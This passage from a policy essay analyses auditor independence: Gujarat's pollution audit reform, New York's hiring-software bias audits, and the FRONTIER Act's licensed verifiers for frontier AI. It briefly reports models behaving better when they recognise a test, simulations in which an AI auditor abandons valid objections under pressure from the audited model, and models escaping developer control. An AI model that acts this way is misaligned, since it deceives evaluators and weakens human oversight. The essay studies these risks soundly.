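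The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference between the systems shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the pollution equipment plants installed, and produced benefits of about $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive". The cost estimate excludes what plants spent running the equipment, and the benefit estimate depends on assumptions about how much harm each unit of pollution does.

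### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers changed several things at once, and the sample was too small to test each one separately, so the trial can't show that changing who pays the auditor would have been enough on its own.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. Without re-measurement, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. With re-measurement but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. A randomly assigned auditor paid $480 still couldn't afford to test anything and might take a bribe. In the first section's inequality, random assignment removes q, the risk of losing a client over a harsh report, and re-measurement raises p, the chance of exposure. This reasoning is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

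The timing gives some weaker evidence. Reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers began paying for accuracy. The old system had no such jump. When the engineers began re-measuring plants in the old system, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately there. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so checking may help even when the client pays, as it seems to have done with the PCAOB's inspections of financial auditors.

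### When only the payer changes

Factory labour audits come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Many clothing, toy and electronics brands require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and hire private auditors to check. These audits can miss fatal dangers. In 2012, hundreds of workers died in a fire at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped behind locked exits, weeks after auditors certified its working conditions.

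Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations, or 5.9 instead of 6.5 on average. The study compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the result.

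The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so factories had less opportunity to shop for a lenient auditor than plants in Gujarat did. That may be why the effect was small, about the same as that of sending an auditor with four fewer training courses. Auditors also reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before.

This was not an experiment, although managers told the researchers that a factory's record didn't influence who paid. Nobody re-inspected the factories, so the true number of violations is unknown. If auditors missed most problems whoever was paying, eliminating the 8% difference would still leave very poor audits. The 8% also can't be compared directly with Gujarat's 80%, because the 8% refers to reported violations and the 80% to false passes. Still, the two studies together suggest that changing only who pays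 would achieve much less than the whole Gujarat package.

### What happened to the reform

The board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's consent, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state. J-PAL notes that the plants pay a fixed price for the audit. So plants can no longer choose their auditors or bargain over the fee, but they do pay it, whereas in the trial someone else paid.

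It also left out the re-measurement. J-PAL's announcement of the reform, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said auditors' work would be double-checked. But in 2019, 3ie found that officials were still only reading the reports and nobody was rechecking the readings on site. A former official said the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspects that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors got in the way. Without re-measurement, the board can't tell whether auditors have gone back to inventing readings.

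Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on similar schemes, but as of 2019 they still let firms certify their own compliance. Neither state had an existing group of private auditors to work with or a court order like Gujarat's.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that call for random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also include audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's duties, and it isn't obvious how this fits with random assignment. In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, law students Nida Adeel and Viraj Thakur point out that nobody has to publish the audit reports. They suggest that regulators review a random sample of audits, which would restore something like the missing checks.

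### Re-measuring an AI safety claim

The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's work because the law specified what to measure and set a limit, and the engineers and auditors used the same method. Checking a claim about an AI system would take more preparation.

First, the second team would need to test the same system as the auditor. An AI product includes a model and its instructions, filters and tools, and the developer can change any of these from week to week. The developer would have to keep a frozen copy of the system and give the second team the same access the auditor had. The auditor would have to record which tasks the model attempted, how many tries and what help it got, and what counted as success.

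The two teams would also have to agree on how much their results could differ by chance. Suppose an auditor reports that a model complied with 2% of harmful requests, and a second team using new requests of the same kind gets 5%. If each team made 100 requests and the model's true rate was the same in both tests, a gap this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. With 500 requests each, it would happen about 1% of the time. The requests need to be new because the developer might have trained the model on the old ones. The second team should also disguise them as ordinary use where it can, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, just as a plant might run its filters only on the day of an audit.

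Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are much harder to check. If an auditor concludes that a model can't break into a well-defended network, and a second team with better tools gets it to do so, the claim was wrong, but the auditor may have been honest and careful. If the second team also fails, perhaps neither found the right approach. The amount of pollution coming from a chimney, by contrast, doesn't depend on the skill of the engineer measuring it. Paying AI auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat, could therefore punish honest ones for being less inventive than the people checking them. It would be fairer to agree on a minimum effort in advance, such as a number of expert hours and a computing budget, and check that the auditor met it.

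Re-measurement also misses whatever the original test left out. Raji and colleagues give the example of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency that regularly tests facial recognition systems but for years didn't measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups. After outside researchers drew attention to the problem, some groups were found to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The agency didn't depend on the companies for fees, but repeating its tests of overall accuracy would not have revealed these differences.

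Random assignment and central payment would be easier to copy, because they don't depend on how anyone measures safety. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and far fewer organisations can assess a frontier AI model. Assessors would also need time to learn how each developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where getting to know a client is costly, and this would suit AI too.

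### AI models as auditors

Developers could get around the shortage of human auditors by having AI models do some of the checking. Models don't need fees or future clients, which might make them immune to pressure. The writer Rohit Krishnan tested this in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026), a set of simulations in which one AI model audited another's decisions.

Krishnan wrote 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and model cards (documents that describe an AI model and its test results). In each case, the first model had some evidence for its decision, but less than the policy required. In one, its decision was to certify an AI system that had passed overall but performed poorly for some small-business customers. Under the policy, such a weakness was important unless the developer had disclosed it or had an approved fix.

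The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the test, the audited model then replied and the auditor gave a final verdict. The auditor often spotted the problem at once, but in 12% of cases it dropped its objection after a reply that contained no new evidence. It typically noted the missing evidence as a caveat and approved the decision anyway. When Krishnan reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence, it dropped its objection in only 4% of cases. In 25 cases where the audited model couldn't reply, the auditor approved nothing it should have rejected. At the overall false approval rate of about 11%, the chance of seeing none in 25 cases would be about 5%.

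These are small simulations, and Krishnan doesn't say which models took part or how many cases the 12% and 4% are based on. Approval was the wrong answer in every case, so an auditor that ignored all explanations would have got a perfect score. In real audits, the company's explanation is sometimes right, so an auditor who always ignores it would make mistakes too. The simulations involved no money, so they don't show how payment affects AI auditors, but they do suggest that an auditor can lose its independence simply by talking to the party it is auditing.

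Krishnan proposes that an auditor who has objected to missing evidence should approve only if the company supplies that evidence or the auditor explains in writing why it is no longer needed. He concedes that this may be too rigid, because a new argument about old facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. Another option is to have a second auditor judge the same evidence without seeing the conversation. This would resemble Gujarat's re-measurement, although a second copy of the same model might make the same mistakes.

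## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place to require outside audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a yearly "bias audit" of some of the software they use to screen job applicants. The employer or the company that sells the software chooses and pays the auditor. Nobody re-measures the results as engineers did in the Gujarat trial.

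The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it began using the tool. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

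An auditor isn't independent if they helped build, sell or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. In practice, the audit fee doesn't count as such an interest. Auditors don't need a licence, and the city keeps no list of approved ones, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

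### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects applicants, the formula is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software puts forward 90 of the men and 48 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 24/30 = 0.8. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests that a hiring practice may be discriminatory and deserves a closer look.

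Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's hypothetical examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares how often members of each group score above the median for all applicants. This can miss the differences that matter most, those among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, so the tool looks fair. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

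The ratio also doesn't measure validity, which is whether the software picks people who would do the job well. Software that chose applicants at random would usually have impact ratios close to 1. The city doesn't require any figures for age or disability either, so even an honest and accurate audit has a narrow scope.

### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits as a job seeker might. In late 2023, they searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of these employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

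The rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent their notices by email or posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

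Employers can easily conclude that the city's rules don't cover their software. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and a CV and a test 30% each, needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and weighs all three equally doesn't. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in the audits. Some of them blamed the narrow definition on lobbying by vendors and large employers.

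Employers that do commission an audit may not want to publish it. A low ratio on a company's website could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, whereas the fine for not posting it can't exceed $547,500 a year and applies only if the city discovers the violation. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. That made a federal investigation less likely, but applicants can still sue.

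The audits that Wright and colleagues found looked suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors had said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below that level. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

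These results differ less than they seem to. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports will contain at least one low ratio. Because many of the groups are small, some low ratios will be due to chance. Employers do publish some unfavourable figures, but nobody knows how many they withhold.

### Data from the client

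An auditor can only analyse the records that the employer or the vendor hands over. Vendors often hold the data, but the law puts no duty on them, and auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had to fight for access. One auditor said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules allow an audit to leave out certain periods, as long as the summary discloses this.

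The city forbids guessing an applicant's race or sex, but interviewees said that auditors often guessed from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

An auditor who has too few real records may use "test data", for which the city sets no standards. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the reports. Some audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which cannot be used to measure how the software treats real people. Several employers that used HireVue's software also posted identical results. This may have been legitimate, because employers can pool their data, but applicants cannot tell from these results how the software treated people at any one employer.

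Missing answers make the results even less certain. In the example above, the impact ratio for women was 0.8. Suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women. If the software rejected all 50, the selection rate for women would be 48/250, or 19%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If it put all 50 forward, the rate would be 98/250, or 39%, which is higher than the rate for men.

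Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the unlikely worst case that all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

Auditors and vendors were sometimes much more confident than this. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but didn't publish how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This looks like rubber-stamping, but the auditor's clients may also have chosen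 not to publish any audits their tools failed.

### The state's audit of the city

The city relies mainly on complaints to find violations, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. It received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post on a review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaint line, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place.

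City officials reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. In a newsletter reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Like DLA Piper, they told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting, one of the busiest auditors under the law, which would gain from stronger enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025. In 2026, the law is still in force, with no minimum ratio and the same narrow definition of a covered tool. Better handling of complaints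 will have limited effect while employers can decide that they aren't covered.

### How much payment explains

Who pays the auditor probably explains only a small part of these poor results. If the city had assigned auditors at random and paid them itself, as researchers did in Gujarat, employers that thought the law didn't apply to them would still have had no audit. The others would have received the same narrow statistic, often with the same gaps in the data, and could still have kept it off their websites. The officials who missed most of the problems at the 32 companies didn't depend on employers for fees.

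But the auditors depend on their clients. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed had audited companies they already worked with, and some earned more from advising clients on AI than from audits. This raises V, the value of keeping the client, well above the audit fee. New York City has no equivalent of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's limits on selling other services to audit clients. Two interviewees worried that the fees could threaten auditors' independence. Others thought working closely with a client improved audits, because the auditor could help the client keep better data.

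However, an employer in New York has little need to pressure its auditor. In Gujarat, the auditor's report went to the regulator, so a polluting plant needed a false reading. A New York employer that gets a bad impact ratio can leave the report unpublished, or give the software less weight in its hiring decisions so that the law no longer applies. Even if the employer publishes the ratio, it can keep using the software.

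If the city closed these escape routes, employers would have a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor, and who pays the auditor would matter more. Nobody has recalculated a sample of the audits from the original records, so we don't know how many of the published ratios are wrong, or whether the errors favour the client.

### HireVue and pymetrics

Two companies that sell hiring software paid for audits before the law existed. One of them, HireVue, sells software that assesses video interviews, and critics had attacked it for analysing candidates' faces. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports that the company hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for a book about harmful algorithms.

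The consultants examined one assessment, which employers used for early-career candidates. ORCAA (2021) describes mapping the concerns of people with a stake in the software, such as minority candidates and employers, and ranking those concerns with HireVue. ORCAA then met HireVue's experts, read documents about how they tested their algorithms and listed improvements for the company to make. This method is good for finding problems that a company has overlooked, but it doesn't include independently re-measuring the software's results.

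HireVue (2021) announced that ORCAA's audit found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In an article that Low (2021) republished, a critic who had read the audit argued that HireVue was misrepresenting it, because it couldn't support such a broad claim about all the company's assessments. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, point out that HireVue had set the audit's scope. In *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021), The Markup used the case to ask whether such audits reduce bias or are "simply good PR".

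HireVue had a partial defence. Its press release named the assessment ORCAA had audited and called it representative, so a careful reader could see how little the audit covered. According to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), HireVue's chief executive said the company wanted to ease people's concerns, and it hired a second firm as part of an effort to have both bias and validity evaluated.

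The other company, pymetrics, sold computer games that measured applicants' traits and compared them with the traits of an employer's successful staff. It paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to examine its source code, under terms that let them publish whatever they found. They asked whether the software applied the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics claimed, and whether errors or tampering could defeat that check. They concluded that the software worked as claimed.

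This audit was also narrow, since it didn't test whether the games identify good employees. In 2022, the chief executive of pymetrics told HR Brew that a study of validity was awaiting publication. The academics wrote their 2021 paper with pymetrics staff, which made them look less independent.

Both companies paid their auditors, but pymetrics would have found it harder to hide a bad result, and anyone could read what the academics had and hadn't checked. An auditor's right to publish therefore gives some protection even when the client pays. But a company that expects to fail is unlikely to grant that right voluntarily, so this approach would work best if the law required it.

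### Certificates for software companies

Software companies also buy certificates to reassure customers about security and privacy. In a common kind, the SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. The company's managers write the description of those controls, so an auditor who signs a report containing prewritten text hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The report becomes a rubber stamp if someone has written the auditor's conclusions before the auditor has tested anything.

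The Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection agency, has brought two cases accusing certifiers of skipping checks behind the privacy and security seals they put on websites. In 2010, ControlScan settled charges that it had awarded seals with little or no verification. In 2014, TRUSTe settled charges that between 2006 and 2013 it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review.

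Careless certification can attract dishonest clients, because a dishonest website has more to gain from a seal. Using data from 2006, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Websites with a seal from BBBOnLine, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. Both certifiers were paid by the websites they certified, so the difference probably came from how strict they were.

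## The FRONTIER Act and licensed private verifiers

Anyone can audit hiring software in New York City without a licence, so auditors can't lose one for poor work. Several American lawmakers want frontier AI to be assessed by private organisations that the government has licensed, which they call independent verification organisations (IVOs). On 23 July 2026, six members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill called the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest AI developers to hire an IVO, which each developer would choose and pay.

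### The case for private verification

In 2023, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of them. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and agencies know too little about AI to write good detailed rules, and that an industry left to regulate itself doesn't answer to the public. Private regulators could hire the experts that government lacks, and the government could still remove a regulator that did badly.

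Supporters also expect private verifiers to adapt faster than the law can. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that developers may learn to build equally capable models with less computing. Some of the most capable models could then fall outside the law until Congress amended it, whereas a verifier could replace an outdated test within weeks.

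King expects former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes to set up verification firms and compete on their track records. Policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. In his version, developers volunteer for certification and get protection from some lawsuits in return. The non-profit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard, the adequate reduction of catastrophic risk, while letting competing verifiers improve their methods for checking whether developers meet it.

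According to Weil, the supporters' favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, an American certifier whose mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay for its tests, yet the tests seem rigorous. Weil replies that a faulty toaster would usually hurt the person who bought it, so buyers want a mark they can trust. But an AI model that hacks a company may harm neither its developer nor the customer using it.

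### California, Connecticut and Illinois

States have tried several versions. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state's attorney general had accredited. It failed in 2026. Weil objects that such protection gives developers reason to do only what qualifies them for it, whereas the risk of being sued gives them reason to take any precaution worth its cost.

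Connecticut enacted a weaker version in spring 2026. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years. An IVO's certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

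### Where the federal bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and lists no later action. In August, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to take it up in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Even committee approval might not have helped much. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

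Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, had not formally joined the revision by 4 December. The revision still relies on IVOs but no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits, which might have blocked the audits in Illinois. The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though Trahan or others can introduce a new bill then.

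Developers may have to hire auditors before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Two different checks

The July bill has the most complete public rules for IVOs. It sets up two separate checks, one on whether a developer keeps its own promises and one on whether its safeguards are good enough. The biggest developers would need both.

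| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its published safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Assessor | A competent outsider, who needs no licence | A licensed IVO |
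| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the government at the same time |
| Ban on tying pay to results | Yes | Not in the bill |

The IVO assessment applies only to developers that meet both size tests, so a start-up that had spent $20 billion but earned little would be exempt. King wants Congress to cover developers that meet either test.

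### The compliance audit

A safety framework explains how a developer measures and limits catastrophic risks. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and if the model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The government sets minimum requirements for the framework, but a developer can easily keep a promise to do only "appropriate" testing, and the compliance auditor doesn't judge whether the framework is strict enough.

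The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This limits V, the value of the client to the auditor, because an auditor who owned shares in the developer could lose far more than its fees by publishing bad news. But the bill doesn't define "financial interest". Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which applies to financial auditors, it also doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, so an auditor with a large consulting contract could still have a lot to lose.

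The developer also can't make any payment depend on the audit's results. In the first section's invented example, the auditor earned $2 million a year from a client worth $20 million to it in total. Under the ban, the auditor gets this year's $2 million whatever it concludes, but the other $18 million still depends on keeping the client. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing the client, leniency is worth $9 million to the auditor with the ban and $10 million without it. The ban prevents crude bribes, but most of the incentive comes from future fees, which don't need to be in a contract.

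The bill is also unclear about how much of the audit report the government would see. Under one clause, officials get a copy with the developer's redactions, while another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publishing. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to clarify some of its auditing provisions, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

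### What an IVO has to judge

An IVO gets access to a very large developer's unredacted records, its staff and its systems, including models that the developer uses only internally. The IVO's report must disclose any important limits on that access. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. If the IVO later learns that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

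These rules let an IVO examine much more than New York's bias auditors can, but the central question it must answer is very hard. The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and its only danger is a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. Its safeguards are acceptable if the chance of disaster is below 0.5%. One expert might estimate 0.3% and another 1%, and it would be hard to show that either was wrong.

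A developer that wanted a favourable report could therefore look for an optimistic IVO and wouldn't need a dishonest one. The standard also leaves plenty of room for self-serving bias. Under the bill, Commerce Department officials must set minimum requirements for assessments, which could narrow the range of estimates, but they would first have to agree on how to estimate the chance of events that have never happened.

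### Who can dismiss an IVO

The bill says only that a very large developer "shall retain" a licensed IVO, which King reads as an IVO "of its choice". The bill doesn't limit what the developer pays, require it to change IVOs after some years, or stop it from dismissing an IVO that has criticized it. So the bill doesn't directly reduce q, the extra chance of losing the client after a harsh report.

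The FRONTIER Act also wouldn't require a developer to explain why it had changed its IVO. The government could notice the change, because developers would have to name their IVO after each assessment. In finance, by contrast, a public company must tell the SEC within four business days that its auditor has left, and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts.

Regulations could fill these gaps. The bill gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest, which must require IVOs to report their funding sources and show their independence from the AI industry. Showing independence is an odd requirement for organisations that the industry pays. Under international ethics rules for accountants, a publicly listed audit client threatens a firm's independence if it supplies more than 15% of the firm's fees for two years in a row. An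 IVO that did only these assessments would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below that level, and there may not be seven very large developers.

A fixed term might work better. If each IVO served a developer for three years, with no early dismissal and no renewal, it couldn't lose assessment work from that developer by writing a harsh report, and q would be close to zero. The Under Secretary could try to impose this as a conflict-of-interest rule, but developers might argue in court that Congress had left the choice to them. Putting the rule in the bill would be safer.

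### The chance of getting caught

Several provisions raise p, the chance that someone discovers a false approval. The IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hide a bad result the way an employer in New York can. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can also demand the unredacted report and the material behind it, which would let them read the files as the PCAOB's inspectors do.

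But a developer that can't hide a harsh report has more reason to choose a lenient IVO, or to argue with its IVO before the report is final. The bill doesn't forbid the IVO from sharing drafts with the developer. Simultaneous reporting would therefore raise q as well as p, and would work best alongside a limit on dismissals.

The most useful provision may be the one that lets the Under Secretary order a licensed IVO to produce a report at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If officials used this power on a random sample of reports, the checks would resemble the re-measurement in Gujarat. However, the bill doesn't require such checks or say who would pay for them, so an official with a small budget might never order one.

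Employees of a developer or an IVO may be the first to know that an assessment is false. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules. The preceding draft included whistleblower protections, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and dropping them probably lowered p.

Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late unless records are made as events happen and verification is truly independent. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it doesn't explicitly require a running record of a developer's safety decisions. Such a record would help an IVO tell what managers knew when they made those decisions.

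The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs and any threats to their independence. The report wouldn't directly change any term in the inequality, but the office could use it to show Congress that developers were dropping strict IVOs and to recommend limits on dismissing them. The office could also criticize the officials who license IVOs, because it answers to Congress, not the Commerce Department.

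### Losing the licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, most of L, an IVO's loss if someone exposes a false approval, would come from losing its licence. Suppose an IVO has n equally valuable clients and would lose them all. L is then n × V, and leniency pays when

q × V > p × n × V

which simplifies to p < q / n. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing the client, an IVO with five clients gains from leniency only if its chance of losing the licence is below 10%. An IVO with one client gains as long as that chance is below 50%. The threat of revocation is therefore weakest for a small IVO that depends on one developer. Few developers are big enough to need an IVO, so many IVOs could be in this position.

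Under the bill, an IVO must lose its licence on several grounds, such as a misleading application, a loss of independence or obsolete methods. It must also lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. Officials could find this without a disaster, for example if new tests showed that the safeguards were inadequate. The IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and can show that the developer failed to carry it out.

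This exception protects an IVO that honestly records a serious weakness, but it also gives the IVO a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the important ones hard to find. Under the rule, an IVO that searched thoroughly but missed a dangerous ability could also lose its licence, just like one that never looked.

A penalty this severe may also be hard to use. If there were three IVOs, revoking one licence could leave several developers without an assessor. The government faced this problem in 2005, three years after Arthur Andersen collapsed, when KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Many people feared losing another large audit firm at the time, and the Justice Department let KPMG pay $456 million and avoid a conviction. The Under Secretary may write rules that require an IVO to correct its work instead of losing its licence, and officials would be more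 likely to use this milder penalty.

Fines could serve as that penalty. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the verification rules, but none for IVOs. It bars an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting anything important in its report, but the only penalty it provides is the loss of the IVO's licence. General criminal law on false statements to the government would still apply, although prosecutors would have to prove that the IVO lied.

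### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except when an IVO's wilful misconduct leads to death or serious physical injury. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that shields the makers of vaccines and other emergency treatments. The definition covers intentional wrongdoing in disregard of a very great risk, but not carelessness, even if it is extreme. People who lost only money or property couldn't sue the IVO, even if it had known that its report was false.

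Those who can sue would find it hard to win. They must prove their case with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. They also can't demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request. Those documents would probably contain the best evidence of a deliberate lie.

Immunity lowers L. In the first section's example, L was $200 million and the auditor stopped gaining from leniency once p reached 5%. If half of that loss was damages, immunity would cut L to $100 million, and the auditor would gain from leniency until p reached 10%.

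There is a reasonable case for some protection. If a catastrophe cost $50 billion and a court held the IVO responsible for 1% of it, the IVO would owe $500 million, which could be many times what it had ever earned from the developer. Organisations with money to lose might refuse the work, leaving it to small firms that have too little money to pay such damages and so gain little from immunity.

Congress could limit an IVO's liability without removing nearly all of it. A cap of, say, ten times the yearly fee would keep the risk predictable and still make carelessness costly. Congress could also protect only IVOs that carried out the tests in their licensed plan. Under the bill's immunity, deterring careless work depends almost entirely on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

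### Weil's objection to developer-chosen verifiers

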